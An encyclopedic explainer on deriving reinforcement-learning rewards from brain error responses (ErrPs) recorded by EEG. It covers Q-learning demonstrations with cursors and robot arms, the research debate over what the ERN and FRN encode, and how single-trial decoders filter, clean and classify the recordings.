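# Brain and Physiological Signals as Reward for Learning Agents

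## From a brain or body signal to a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and it shifts its behaviour towards actions that earn higher rewards. Usually an engineer writes a formula for the reward, or people provide it by pressing buttons and comparing results. Since about 2010, a small research field has tried to derive it from the involuntary reactions of a person who is watching. When an observer sees a robot reach the wrong way, their brain produces a brief electrical response called the error-related potential (ErrP). Electrodes on the scalp record this response, and a classifier, called the decoder, turns the recording into a reward for the robot. Researchers have also tried using skin conductance, pulse and blood oxygen in the outer brain.

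*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) calls such signals intrinsic feedback, to distinguish them from explicit feedback, such as a button push, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or tone of voice. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) uses "implicit" for brain signals.

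### A learning agent on nine squares

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) put a cursor on a row of nine squares with a target at one end. The person at the screen could see the target, but the program that moved the cursor had no information about it.

The state is the square the cursor occupies, and the action is one step left or right. The reward is +1 if the decoder classifies the observer's response as "correct" and −1 if it classifies it as "error". The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a good policy moves the cursor towards the target from every square. The value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and choosing the best actions afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Iturrate and colleagues set the discount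 factor, γ, to 0.4, so a reward one step later counts for 0.4 of an immediate one, and one two steps later for 0.16.

Their algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with one value Q for each pair of state *s* and action *a*. After every step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward and *s′* is the square where the cursor has landed. The term in brackets is the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and the table's prediction. The learning rate α was 0.1, so each update closes a tenth of that gap.

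Suppose the target is at the right end, every entry is zero, and the cursor steps left from the fourth square. The observer's brain reacts, the reward is −1, and the entry for "left" on that square falls to −0.1. Later the cursor steps right from the same square, the reward is +1, and the entry for "right" rises to 0.1. The policy now picks "right" there. If the decoder then mistakes another leftward step for a correct one, the entry for "left" rises from −0.1 to 0.01 (with the neighbouring entries still at zero). This false grade has undone the earlier true grade for "left", and the entry for "right" is still higher only because the true grades outnumber the false ones.

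The program also has to try moves whose value it cannot yet estimate, so it began by choosing every move at random and gradually reduced the share of random moves to a minimum of 20 per cent.

### Finding a response in the EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage through electrodes on the scalp. When chemical messengers bind to a nerve cell, they change the flow of ions across its membrane. Each change is small, but the combined changes from many cells can be detected at the scalp. EEG tracks this activity to the millisecond but is poor at locating where in the brain it occurs.

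An event-related potential is the part of the recording that follows an event, such as a flash or a robot's movement, with a regular shape and delay. In a single epoch, the short stretch cut out around one event, the rest of the brain's activity mostly hides it, along with eye blinks, muscle activity and electrical interference. Averaging brings it out. Write epoch *k* as

$$x_k(t) = s(t) + n_k(t)$$

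where *s* is the response and *n* the noise. If *s* is the same every time and the noise is independent from one epoch to the next, the average of *N* epochs keeps *s* whole while the typical size of the noise shrinks by a factor of √*N*. A hundred epochs cut the noise to a tenth. The assumption about *s* matters, because a response whose delay wanders from trial to trial comes out of the average blurred and flattened.

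To isolate the response specific to errors, researchers average the epochs after wrong actions and subtract the average of those after correct ones. Published plots of the ErrP usually show this difference. Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, doubt that every peak in the difference necessarily reflects error processing, but add that engineers can mostly ignore this question if the difference helps them distinguish the two classes of epoch.

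A learning agent needs a reward after each action, so the decoder has to work from one noisy epoch instead of averaging over a hundred repetitions.

### Own errors, feedback and the errors of machines

When people press the wrong key in a speeded task, a negative deflection called the error-related negativity (ERN) appears over the front and centre of the scalp within about 100 milliseconds. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) puts its peak at roughly 50 milliseconds. The ERN occurs without external feedback about the mistake. A slower positive wave, which researchers link to awareness of the error, often follows.

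Sometimes people cannot judge their own performance without feedback. In one classic experiment, they had to press a button when they thought a second had passed, and a signal then showed them how they had done. The feedback-related negativity (FRN) comes about 250 milliseconds after such a signal. LoTemplio and colleagues report that many researchers have changed how they interpret the FRN and now think that good news produces a positive wave, which is weaker or missing after bad news.

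A similar response appears when a person watches someone else make a mistake, and also when a machine makes one, which is what makes it useful for robotics. Engineers distinguish interaction errors, in which the person gives a command and the machine does something else, from observation errors, in which the person only watches and has no control. The first four rows below come from experimenters' reported timings, which Fidêncio and colleagues collected, and the last row comes from Iturrate and colleagues.

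| What goes wrong | Time zero | Reported deflections |
|---|---|---|
| The person presses a wrong key | Key press | Negative at about 80 ms, positive at 200–500 ms |
| The person learns that a choice was wrong | Feedback | Negative at 230–330 ms |
| A cursor disobeys the person's command | Cursor step | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 250, positive at 320, negative at 450 |
| A cursor under observation moves away from its target | Cursor step | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 260, positive at 330 |
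| A robot arm under observation moves away from its target | Start of movement | Positive at about 300 ms, negative at about 500 |

These are rough guides. Fidêncio and colleagues tried to match peaks to kinds of error but gave up because similar tasks had produced different waves, so "ErrP" is a loose term. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) defend it as a convenient umbrella term for applied work but grant that it weakens the link to basic neuroscience.

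Someone who shares a task with a robot will also make mistakes, and a decoder that does not distinguish the person's mistakes from the robot's would punish the robot for both. *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors* addresses this problem for people and machines that handle an object together.

### One robot action, from eye to policy

The third experiment by Iturrate and colleagues used a real robot arm, two metres from the observer. The arm pointed at one of 13 positions spaced 15 centimetres apart on a transparent panel, and could move one position left, right, up or down. For example, the arm might move down when the target is at the top.

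The computer marks the moment the observer sees the movement begin. It then extracts the signal from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the mark at eight electrodes over the front and middle of the head, already filtered to keep only slow waves of 1 to 10 cycles per second. At 64 samples a second, this gives 39 samples per electrode, or 312 numbers in all. The decoder uses only the most informative of these, 36 on average. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, and the sum indicates how likely it is that the observer perceived an error. The weights come from an earlier calibration session in which the same observer watched around 350 movements, a fifth of them deliberately wrong.

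If the sum falls on the "error" side of the threshold, the reward is −1. Q-learning then lowers the value of "down" at that position, so the arm becomes less likely to move down from there. A new action starts 2.5 to 4 seconds after the last. Within a run of 100 actions, the arm learned reasonably direct routes.

Other systems change individual links. Kim keeps the decoder's probability of an error, *p*, and uses 1 − *p* as a graded reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes an agent that receives a term of this kind in addition to the task's own sparse reward, which is zero on most steps. Adding a term to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

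A larger difference is whether people watch the agent as it learns. Observers in the robot-arm experiment did this and gave live feedback. Kim trained a simulated arm on replayed feedback, using brain recordings from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. Replayed feedback can test whether an algorithm copes with realistic decoder errors, but it cannot show how people's responses change as the agent they are watching improves.

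Signals from elsewhere in the body go through the same chain but take longer to appear. Skin conductance takes a second or more to rise after an event, and the blood-oxygen changes measured by functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also lag by seconds. By then, a robot that acts every second will have moved again, so the system has to determine which move caused the reaction.

### Reading reactions and taking commands

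Users control an active brain-computer interface on purpose. For example, the user imagines moving the left or right hand, and the software turns the resulting change in brain rhythms into a cursor command. A passive interface reads reactions the user would have anyway, such as the ErrPs used as reward.

A system can use brain signals both as commands and as reward. Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, designed one in which the user selects a direction by imagining hand movements, and the error-related potential (ErrP) is used to evaluate the computer's interpretation. They argue that the ErrP suits reinforcement learning because it indicates only that something went wrong, not what would have been right, and a reward needs no more than that. Their test covered only the learning step, since it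 ran offline and used the true labels in place of decoded brain responses.

A passive interface still needs an attentive user. Chavarriaga and colleagues report smaller ErrPs in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews studies in which the response also shrank when people did mental arithmetic alongside the task and when they grew bored.

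### Origins

The first evidence of an error detector in the human brain came from implanted electrodes in the 1960s. Modern work began in 1990 and 1991, when Michael Falkenstein's group in Dortmund and William Gehring's group in the United States independently reported the ERN. The Dortmund paper, *Effects of crossmodal divided attention on late ERP components* (1991), compared wrong and correct key presses in a two-handed choice task and found the large frontal negativity in the difference between them. By 2000 engineers had seen a related response in people whose brain-controlled cursor had missed its target, and at first they used it to cancel the faulty command. In 2010 Chavarriaga and Millán showed with recordings from six people that a cursor could learn a policy from decoded ErrPs. The same year Iturrate and colleagues demonstrated such learning online with a simulated robot and two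 observers.

### The attraction and the doubts

One argument for using error-related potentials (ErrPs) as reward is their speed. Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, place the components of the response within 500 milliseconds. A deliberate key press can come nearly as soon, so the stronger argument is that ErrPs require less effort. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) presents them as automatic and involuntary, which allows evaluations to be collected without interrupting the task. That would matter where evaluators have little time. *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of robot-assisted surgery, is motivated by the difficulty of getting busy physicians to label a robot's actions.

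In the experiments so far, the brain response itself takes no effort, but watching the task does. Iturrate and colleagues asked their participants to judge every movement and to save their blinks for rest periods. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, a separate group of nine people gave the cursor task a mean of 28 and the real robot 47.

The case for people who cannot speak or move is more distinctive, because they may be unable to press a button. Poole and Lee name amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body, and locked-in states as long-standing motives for brain-computer interfaces. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a study of six people with severe motor disabilities, five of them with ALS. The ALS patients' ErrPs resembled those of healthy users and helped to correct a spelling device. This result is encouraging about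 the signal, but the device corrected letters and did not learn a policy from rewards. The 12 volunteers who taught the robot arm were able-bodied and in their early twenties.

Despite these attractions, there are doubts about using the signals as rewards, because they can be misread and take time to calibrate. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 per cent across the 13 articles that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, all of them laboratory studies, and each misreading gives the agent a false reward. Calibration for the robot and cursor tasks took an average of 25 minutes per person and experiment, before the device had learned anything, while a button needs no calibration.

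The third doubt is about what the signal means, and better electrodes would not remove it. Iturrate and colleagues describe the ErrP as a response to actions that do not match the user's expectations, then use it to judge whether the action was right. In their tasks, unexpected actions are also wrong, because the observer knows the target and expects the device to approach it. In other tasks, a robot may do something unexpected but welcome, or repeat an unwanted move so often that it no longer surprises the observer.

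## What the brain's error response encodes

In the cursor and robot tasks, the wrong moves are also the unexpected ones, so recordings from these tasks cannot show whether error or surprise evokes the ErrP. Psychologists have debated a closely related question since the early 1990s, but most of their volunteers pressed keys, gambled for small sums or waited for electric shocks, and few watched machines. The debate centres on the ERN, which follows a person's own error, and the FRN, which follows feedback about an outcome.

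### Five explanations

The oldest explanation of the ERN is the mismatch theory. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, and according to the theory it compares this copy with the response it meant to make. If the two differ, the ERN appears. The comparison needs no sensation from the moving finger, which would account for how soon the wave appears. The theory predicts no wave after a correct response, but Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, describe a smaller wave after correct key presses, with the same timing and roughly the same position on the scalp. LoTemplio and colleagues report the further objection that the theory doesn't explain why the brain would make the error if it already held the right response.

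Matthew Botvinick, Nick Yeung and others proposed that the ERN measures competition between responses. Someone in a hurry may press the left key while evidence for the right key is still accumulating, so the brain briefly prepares both responses. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects this conflict. This conflict-monitoring theory doesn't require the brain to store the correct answer, and it predicts a wave after correct responses too, if the wrong response competed strongly. Some experiments support it. The wave after correct responses is larger when distracting symbols suggest the wrong key, especially if such trials are rare. Other experiments fit the theory poorly. LoTemplio and colleagues describe one in which a harder task enlarged the wave after correct responses but shrank the ERN, which should not happen if both measure conflict.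 They suspect that the brain monitors both conflict and errors.

Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles argued in 2002 that the ERN and FRN reflect a learning signal. Certain neurons in the midbrain release more dopamine when an event is better than expected and less when it is worse. In their account, dopamine inhibits cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, so when dopamine dips, these cells become more active and together produce a negative wave at the scalp. The wave's timing depends on when the brain detects that the outcome is worse than expected. A beginner who does not know which key is right learns of a mistake from the feedback, which produces an FRN. An experienced player recognizes the mistake as soon as the finger moves, which produces an ERN. Consistent with this, the ERN is smaller while people still rely on feedback and grows as they learn the task.

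LoTemplio and colleagues describe the evidence linking the error-related negativity (ERN) to dopamine as mixed. They also describe a study of 874 people in which a larger ERN preceded a slower response on the next trial. This slowing is not clear evidence of learning, because slowing down does not reliably make people more accurate.

Alexander and Brown's predicted response-outcome model drops the distinction between good and bad outcomes. In this model, the medial frontal cortex learns which outcomes tend to follow an action and responds when an expected outcome fails to occur. An unexpected success should therefore evoke the same negativity as an unexpected failure.

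Affective and motivational accounts are looser, treating the response as a sign of how bad an event feels or how much it matters. Somon and colleagues review supporting evidence that the error positivity, the slower wave that often follows the ERN, appears after genuine errors but not deliberate ones and is reduced by a bad mood. Other studies contradict several of these results. If the FRN reflected feelings, it should correlate with people's reports of them, but Stewardson and Sambrook (2021) note in *Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli* that the two correlate poorly. Importance is easier to test than feeling because an experimenter can change what is at stake.

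### Escaping a shock

In most experiments the unexpected events are also the bad ones, so several of these theories make the same prediction. They come apart when something unexpectedly good happens. Let *r* be the value of an outcome and *V* the value the person expected. The signed prediction error is

$$\delta = r - V$$

and the unsigned prediction error, or surprise, is its size |δ|. The term in brackets in the Q-learning rule for the nine-square cursor is a signed prediction error, with the discounted value of the next square added to *r*.

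A third quantity has caused much confusion. Let *m* be the amount of something that arrives, whether or not the person wants it. Then

$$\sigma = m - \mathbb{E}[m]$$

is positive when more arrives than expected and negative when less does. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, contrast this "more or less" error with the "better or worse" error δ.

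Suppose a person is warned of an 80 per cent chance of a shock, and no shock comes. If a shock is worth −1 and its absence 0, the expected value was −0.8, so δ is 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8. Holroyd and Coles's theory predicts a rise in dopamine and no negative wave. Alexander and Brown's model predicts a negative wave, because the expected event did not occur. The "more or less" account also predicts one, since σ is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The mismatch and conflict theories predict nothing, because the person has not made a response.

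The table gives the three quantities for four outcomes, each of which had a 20 per cent chance.

| Outcome | Signed error δ | Surprise | More or less σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money arrives | +0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Money fails to arrive | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| A shock arrives | −0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| A shock fails to arrive | +0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In the two money rows, δ and σ are identical, so experiments that offer people only money, as most have done, cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires something unpleasant. Many papers use "salience" or "unsigned" for both surprise and σ, although the two make different predictions.

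### Tests with money, losses and pain

Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy challenged Holroyd and Coles in 2013, in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*. People in their experiment could receive money in some blocks of trials and painful shocks in others. As expected, missing out on money evoked a more negative wave than receiving it. But escaping a shock also evoked a more negative wave than getting one.

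Huang and Yu replaced the shocks with lost money, so both halves of the experiment used money. Fifteen people saw a pie chart showing the true odds, either 70 or 30 per cent, and then the outcome. The average voltage between 200 and 320 milliseconds was 0.32 microvolts when a win or loss did not occur and 2.07 when it did. The difference was larger for losses (2.42) than for wins (1.08), and the wave was clearly more negative after "no loss" than after a loss.

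The wave also varied with the odds, averaging 0.57 microvolts for rare outcomes and 1.82 for common ones. σ alone does not explain this, because a rare win is further above expectation than a common one and should give a *less* negative wave. The simplest reading is that the wave reflected both surprise and whether the outcome was more or less than expected.

A larger experiment also provided evidence against the signed error. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* (Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues, 2020) analysed data from 51 people who had to press a button quickly to win points, to avoid losing points, or for no points. The program kept adjusting the time limit so that they succeeded on about two thirds of trials. The FRN was 0.70 microvolts more negative after failing to win than after winning, but 1.01 microvolts more negative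 after avoiding a loss than after losing. When no points were at stake, the FRN was the same after success and failure.

The result fits the "more or less" column better than it fits Rawls and colleagues' description of it as an unsigned prediction error. Losses were rarer than avoided losses, so if the FRN reflected only surprise, it should have been more negative for losses. Failures were also rare in the condition without points, but they did not change the FRN.

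These findings challenge the signed account, but other groups have found the opposite. In *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials*, Stewardson and Sambrook reviewed six earlier experiments that used shocks, noise or unpleasant tastes. The wave reversed in the four experiments where people passively received outcomes, but not in the two where they chose an action and then learned its result. Stewardson and Sambrook suggested that the brain may compute a signed error mainly when there is an action to evaluate.

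Forty-five students took part in the experiment. The reward was two pence and the sound of a cash till, and the punishment was a burst of white noise, as loud as each student would tolerate. In the active blocks, students chose between two keys, one of which led to the better outcome 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. In the passive blocks, they watched symbols that signalled the outcome.

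When the students chose, the brain's response was more negative to bad news than to good news, for both money (210 to 270 milliseconds) and noise (270 to 320 milliseconds), as expected if it encodes a signed error. When they only watched, the effect persisted for money but disappeared for noise. Stewardson and Sambrook conclude that a strong signed response, which depends largely on acting, overlaps with a weaker, earlier response to anything that matters. The two add up for money but at first oppose each other for noise, which would explain why the effect came later for noise.

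The explanation has gaps. It predicts that the wave will reverse in people who passively await noise, but the reversal was not statistically reliable. In the experiment by Rawls and colleagues, the wave reversed even though the volunteers were active. Lost points may not work like noise, however. Stewardson and Sambrook argue that money can only ever be a reward, and that it is unclear whether a loss counts as something arriving. The volunteers who raced the clock also had nothing to learn about which button to press.

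Attention may affect the FRN as much as action does. Stewardson and Sambrook cite a 2020 experiment in which Gu, Liu and colleagues reversed the FRN to monetary losses by telling people to focus on whether their predictions came true. When they told people to focus on the reward, the usual order returned.

All these experiments measured the response to a symbol or message. In 2021, Stewardson and Sambrook measured the response to the shock itself. A stronger shock evokes a larger potential just because it is stronger, so they compared shocks of the same medium strength. The medium shock was bad news when the alternative was a weak shock, and a relief when the alternative was a strong one. The brain's response differed between these cases in the direction that a signed error predicts, but the difference was earlier and briefer than a normal FRN. They suspect that other processes contribute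 besides the dopamine signal.

Brain scans have not settled whether the feedback-related negativity (FRN) reflects a signed prediction error or salience. *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, while people predicted and then received money or shocks. Activity in three areas, mainly visual and frontal, followed the prediction error in the same direction for both. No area followed it in opposite directions, as a signed error would require. But the three areas did not include the anterior cingulate cortex, which is usually thought to produce the FRN, so the scans reveal little about the FRN itself.

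### Surprise in the same half-second

Some of the disagreement may come from treating a whole second of brain activity as one response. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (Frömer, Nassar and colleagues, 2021), 40 people learned to press a button after a target interval they had not been told. After each press, they estimated how far off they were and how sure they were, then saw the true error.

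The size of a miss, the signed error (how much better or worse the result is than expected) and the surprise usually go together, but they can be separated. For example, a dart player might expect to miss by 20 centimetres to the left but miss by 20 centimetres to the right. The miss is large, but the result is exactly as good as expected, so the signed error is zero. The player is still very surprised, because the dart landed 40 centimetres from where they thought it would.

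The FRN, measured between 200 and 300 milliseconds, was larger when the result was worse than the person had predicted. Neither the size of the miss nor surprise reliably affected it. The P3a, a frontal positive wave about a tenth of a second later, was larger when the result was more surprising and when people had been confident in their prediction. Both waves fall within the 200 to 800 millisecond window that Iturrate and colleagues used as input to the decoder for their robot arm.

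Surprise can affect the EEG even earlier. In *Electrophysiological correlates of prediction formation* (Wischnewski and Schutter, 2019), 20 people judged which of two vases cost more and then saw the opinion of an expert they believed was right 80 per cent of the time. Unexpected outcomes, whether good or bad, changed the EEG about 100 milliseconds after the feedback. Responses to reward and punishment began to differ at around 200 milliseconds.

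Brain rhythms carry different information from the averaged wave. Rawls and colleagues also measured frontal midline theta, activity of 4 to 8 cycles per second at the same electrode. Theta rose after failures when people were playing for points and when nothing was at stake, but not when they were trying to avoid a loss. A failure with nothing at stake therefore changed theta but not the FRN. Rawls and colleagues interpret theta as a general alarm that combines surprise, threat and the need for more control. Someone watching a robot arm in a laboratory also has no points at stake, and the decoder for the arm kept frequencies from 1 to 10 cycles per second, so it may have used theta as well as anything like an FRN.

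Expectation usually affects the FRN, but not always. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, the FRN was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones and larger for unexpected answers than for expected ones. The effect of correctness was about twice as strong as the effect of expectation. Huang and Yu mention earlier experiments in which the FRN to negative feedback was the same size however likely that feedback was. In another experiment, the odds affected the FRN only if people made their prediction after placing the bet, just before the result.

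According to *Human striatum is differentially activated by delayed, omitted, and immediate registering feedback*, Holroyd's group found that neutral feedback evoked as large a negativity as bad feedback when people had hoped for good feedback. The group suggested that the brain sorts outcomes into "goal reached" and "goal not reached", with no separate category for neutral ones.

The broadest evidence comes from *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs* (Sambrook and Goslin, 2015), which pooled the average waveforms of 55 studies. The FRN behaved like a signed prediction error, most clearly between 240 and 340 milliseconds. All 27 studies for which individual participants' data were available showed the effect in the same direction, with an average difference of 2.16 microvolts between bad and good outcomes, about as large as its standard deviation.

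The effect is therefore not in doubt, but the size and likelihood of the reward also strongly affected much of the waveform, whether the outcome was good or bad. Rawls and colleagues point out that Sambrook and Goslin's studies covered only positive reinforcement, where δ and σ cannot be separated.

Even a response that appears signed may combine separate responses. Hoy et al. analysed single trials from a time-estimation task, treating wins and losses separately. Losses evoked a frontal theta response, and wins evoked a slower response towards the back of the head. Both responses were unsigned and grew with the size of the prediction error, but the negative wave for losses and the positive wave for wins overlapped in time, so together they looked like one scale from bad to good.

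### Is it a negativity at all?

The name "feedback-related negativity" (FRN) implies that bad outcomes make the signal more negative. Researchers usually measure the FRN by subtracting the wave after good outcomes from the wave after bad ones, which doesn't show which of the two has changed. Suppose every outcome evokes a wave of −4 microvolts and good outcomes add +3. The difference between bad and good is then −4 − (−1) = −3. The difference would also be −3 if good outcomes added nothing and bad outcomes added −3.

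Albrecht, Ghio and Bellebaum (2026), in *Action or Stimulus*, describe evidence for the first version. An earlier study statistically split the signal into components and found a negative one that was identical after rewards and non-rewards, and a positive one that appeared only after rewards. Many researchers now call the positive component the reward positivity. It would explain why several experiments have found strong effects of expectation for good outcomes and weak ones for bad outcomes. Stewardson and Sambrook also found a graded response to the size of better-than-expected outcomes in the noise and money experiment, but no comparable response to worse-than-expected outcomes. The graded response came later than the FRN and further back on the head.

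The switch is not complete. Albrecht and colleagues cite recent studies in which the response to bad outcomes was more negative the less people expected them. They also mention a compromise in which the positivity follows unexpected good outcomes and a separate negativity follows unexpected bad ones. It is still unclear which components make up the signal, but they expect their own measurements to reflect mainly the negativity.

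Their own experiment, with 43 people, also examined the role of action. The task was ambiguous enough that people could believe a reward depended on either the button they had pressed or the symbol they had chosen. The brain's response differed more between good and bad feedback in people who gave some credit to the button. So feeling responsible for an outcome seems to affect the response, even when everyone performs the same task.

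### From one's own slips to a machine's

Little of this evidence involves watching a machine. The mismatch and conflict theories are based on studies of people's own key presses, and the experiments on value and surprise gave people information about their own money, pain or timing. Somon and colleagues reviewed brain responses to mistakes made by others. When an observer sees another person make an error, a negative wave appears about 230 to 250 milliseconds later, often followed by a positive one. Errors by computers and virtual characters produce similar waves with similar timing.

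Somon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sat still and watched a computer generate wins and losses, yet still produced an FRN. They had no motor command to compare and no competing responses to resolve, so theories based on predicted outcomes, signed or unsigned, explain the result better than theories that depend on those processes.

Machine errors also evoke a later negative wave, between 400 and 550 milliseconds. Somon and colleagues connect it to the N400, best known as the response to a word that makes no sense in its sentence. A similar wave follows a sequence of movements with an incongruous ending. The wave after machine errors therefore seems to reflect a failed expectation about what comes next more than disappointment, although the resemblance is only suggestive.

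The two situations may not be equivalent. People feel less empathy for robots that look less human. They also feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, and feeling less responsible is associated with a smaller FRN after a bad outcome. If the signed response depends on acting, as Stewardson and Sambrook believe, it should be weak in someone who only watches, and responses to surprise and importance should make up more of the remaining signal. However, robot experiments differ from Stewardson and Sambrook's passive condition because observers know the robot's goal and judge each move against it.

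### Larger errors, larger responses

It would be useful to know whether the brain responds differently when a robot misses by a centimetre than when it drops the cup. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2023), 16 people steered a cursor to a target with a joystick. On 30 per cent of trials, the cursor suddenly veered off at an angle. The angle was 20, 40 or 60 degrees in the first two sessions, and ranged from 3 to 60 degrees in steps of 3 in the third.

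Larger angles evoked larger and earlier waves. The decoder's output, an estimated probability of error, averaged 0.21 when the cursor moved as directed and 0.86 at 60 degrees in the third session. It rose roughly linearly up to 30 degrees and then levelled off. In a control experiment, the same pattern appeared when people steered the cursor and when they watched a playback, so the pattern does not depend on being in control.

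The plateau may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Several found that the response grows with the size of the error, including one in which people watched a virtual character make mistakes. Another found no difference in the response between rotations of 45 and 180 degrees, but both angles lie beyond the point where the curve flattens.

A rising average does not prove that each response is graded. If people notice small deviations on only some trials, the average for those deviations will be smaller even if every noticed error evokes the same wave. This probably explains part of the rise. When asked whether the cursor had veered, people on average began to answer "maybe" at about 8 degrees and "yes" at about 12, and the angle at which the decoder began to detect errors correlated with their answers across people (0.60). But the decoder's output kept rising well past 12 degrees, and the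 "maybe" trials showed smaller, later waves instead of none, which suggests that the responses are partly graded.

The response Iwane and colleagues measured is best described as tracking how far a movement visibly departed from the one the person expected, rather than how serious the error was. Somon and colleagues cite a gambling study in which the response did not vary with the amount won or lost, for either the player or an observer. Rawls and colleagues did find an effect of the stakes, but in the opposite direction from the cursor result. The FRN was less negative when more points were involved, for both gains and losses.

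When people choose an action and then learn the result, a signed prediction error is still the best single description of the FRN, though surprise and importance affect the same part of the recording and can sometimes reverse the wave. When people watch a machine, the evidence supports only the claim that the response follows a visible violation of their expectations of it and grows with the violation up to a point. The violations in those experiments were nearly always errors, so it is unclear how much of the response depends on the outcome being bad.

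## Detecting an error response in a single trial

The decoder has to detect the error-related potential (ErrP) in a single epoch, which *The Deep-Match Framework for Event-Related Potential Detection in EEG* (2026) still describes as a major challenge.

### A few microvolts in a noisy recording

In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) asked 15 people to steer a robot arm to a target by moving their hand on a table. In 30 per cent of trials, the arm stopped following the hand and rose by 5 centimetres. The average response over the front and middle of the head reached +8.5 microvolts about 350 milliseconds after the fault and −7.0 microvolts about 570 milliseconds after it.

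Subtler errors evoke much weaker responses. In *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026) rotated a cursor's path by 3 to 12 degrees. At 6 degrees, the late positive wave averaged 1.5 microvolts when people noticed the rotation and 0.4 microvolts when they missed it.

By comparison, the brain's ongoing rhythms often swing by tens of microvolts, and a blink can produce more than 100. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so any eye movement changes the voltage across the scalp. Tensing the jaw, forehead or neck muscles adds fast electrical activity.

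If errors raise the voltage at one electrode and one moment by 5 microvolts on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, a threshold halfway between the error and non-error averages classifies 60 per cent of epochs correctly (Φ(0.25), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). Nine equally informative measurements with independent noise would raise this to 77 per cent (Φ(0.75)). Decoders therefore combine many electrodes and time points, although real EEG measurements share much of their noise, so each extra one usually helps less than in this example.

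### From recording to verdict

The first step is filtering. ErrPs consist mainly of slow waves, so most decoders discard frequencies above 10 or 20 cycles per second, which removes much of the muscle activity. They usually discard the slowest drifts too. In a live system the filter must be causal, meaning its output depends only on past samples. Causal filters delay and distort the wave. In the robot-arm experiment, a negative wave that normally comes before the large positive one appeared after it, and Lopes-Dias and colleagues attribute the change entirely to the filter.

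Next, the computer cuts out an epoch at a fixed delay after the event. This time-locking requires knowing when the person could see the error. The robot arm began its wrong movement an average of 210 milliseconds after the computer marked the error, so epochs timed from the mark would have been badly misaligned.

Artefact removal deals mainly with the eyes. The participants of Liu and colleagues began each session by rolling their eyes, looking up, down and sideways, and blinking, for 90 seconds in all. From such a recording, software can estimate how strongly eye activity reaches each scalp electrode and then subtract it:

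$$x_{\text{clean}}(t) = x(t) - B\,e(t)$$

Here *x* is the scalp recording, *e* the signal from electrodes near the eyes, and *B* the matrix of estimated strengths. Another method, independent component analysis, splits the recording into statistically independent sources and discards those that look like blinks, heartbeats or muscle activity.

A spatial filter then combines the electrode signals into a weighted sum, *y*(*t*) = *w*ᵀ*x*(*t*). The xDAWN algorithm chooses the weights *w* that make the evoked response as strong as possible relative to the whole recording. Liu and colleagues used a related method, canonical correlation analysis, to reduce 32 electrodes to three channels. From each channel they took 20 voltages between 200 and 800 milliseconds and the power at four slow frequencies, which gave 72 features per epoch.

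The last step is classification. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) assumes that the features of error and correct epochs scatter around two different averages, μ_E and μ_C, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The weights and the probability of an error are then

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_E - \mu_C), \qquad p(\text{error}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}x+b)}}$$

where *x* now stands for the features and *b* is a constant. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives noisy features less weight and avoids counting the same information twice. The difficulty is estimating Σ from little data. Lopes-Dias and colleagues had 240 calibration trials per person, 72 of them errors, and about 140 features, so Σ had nearly 10,000 separate entries. They used shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix with equal variances and no correlations.

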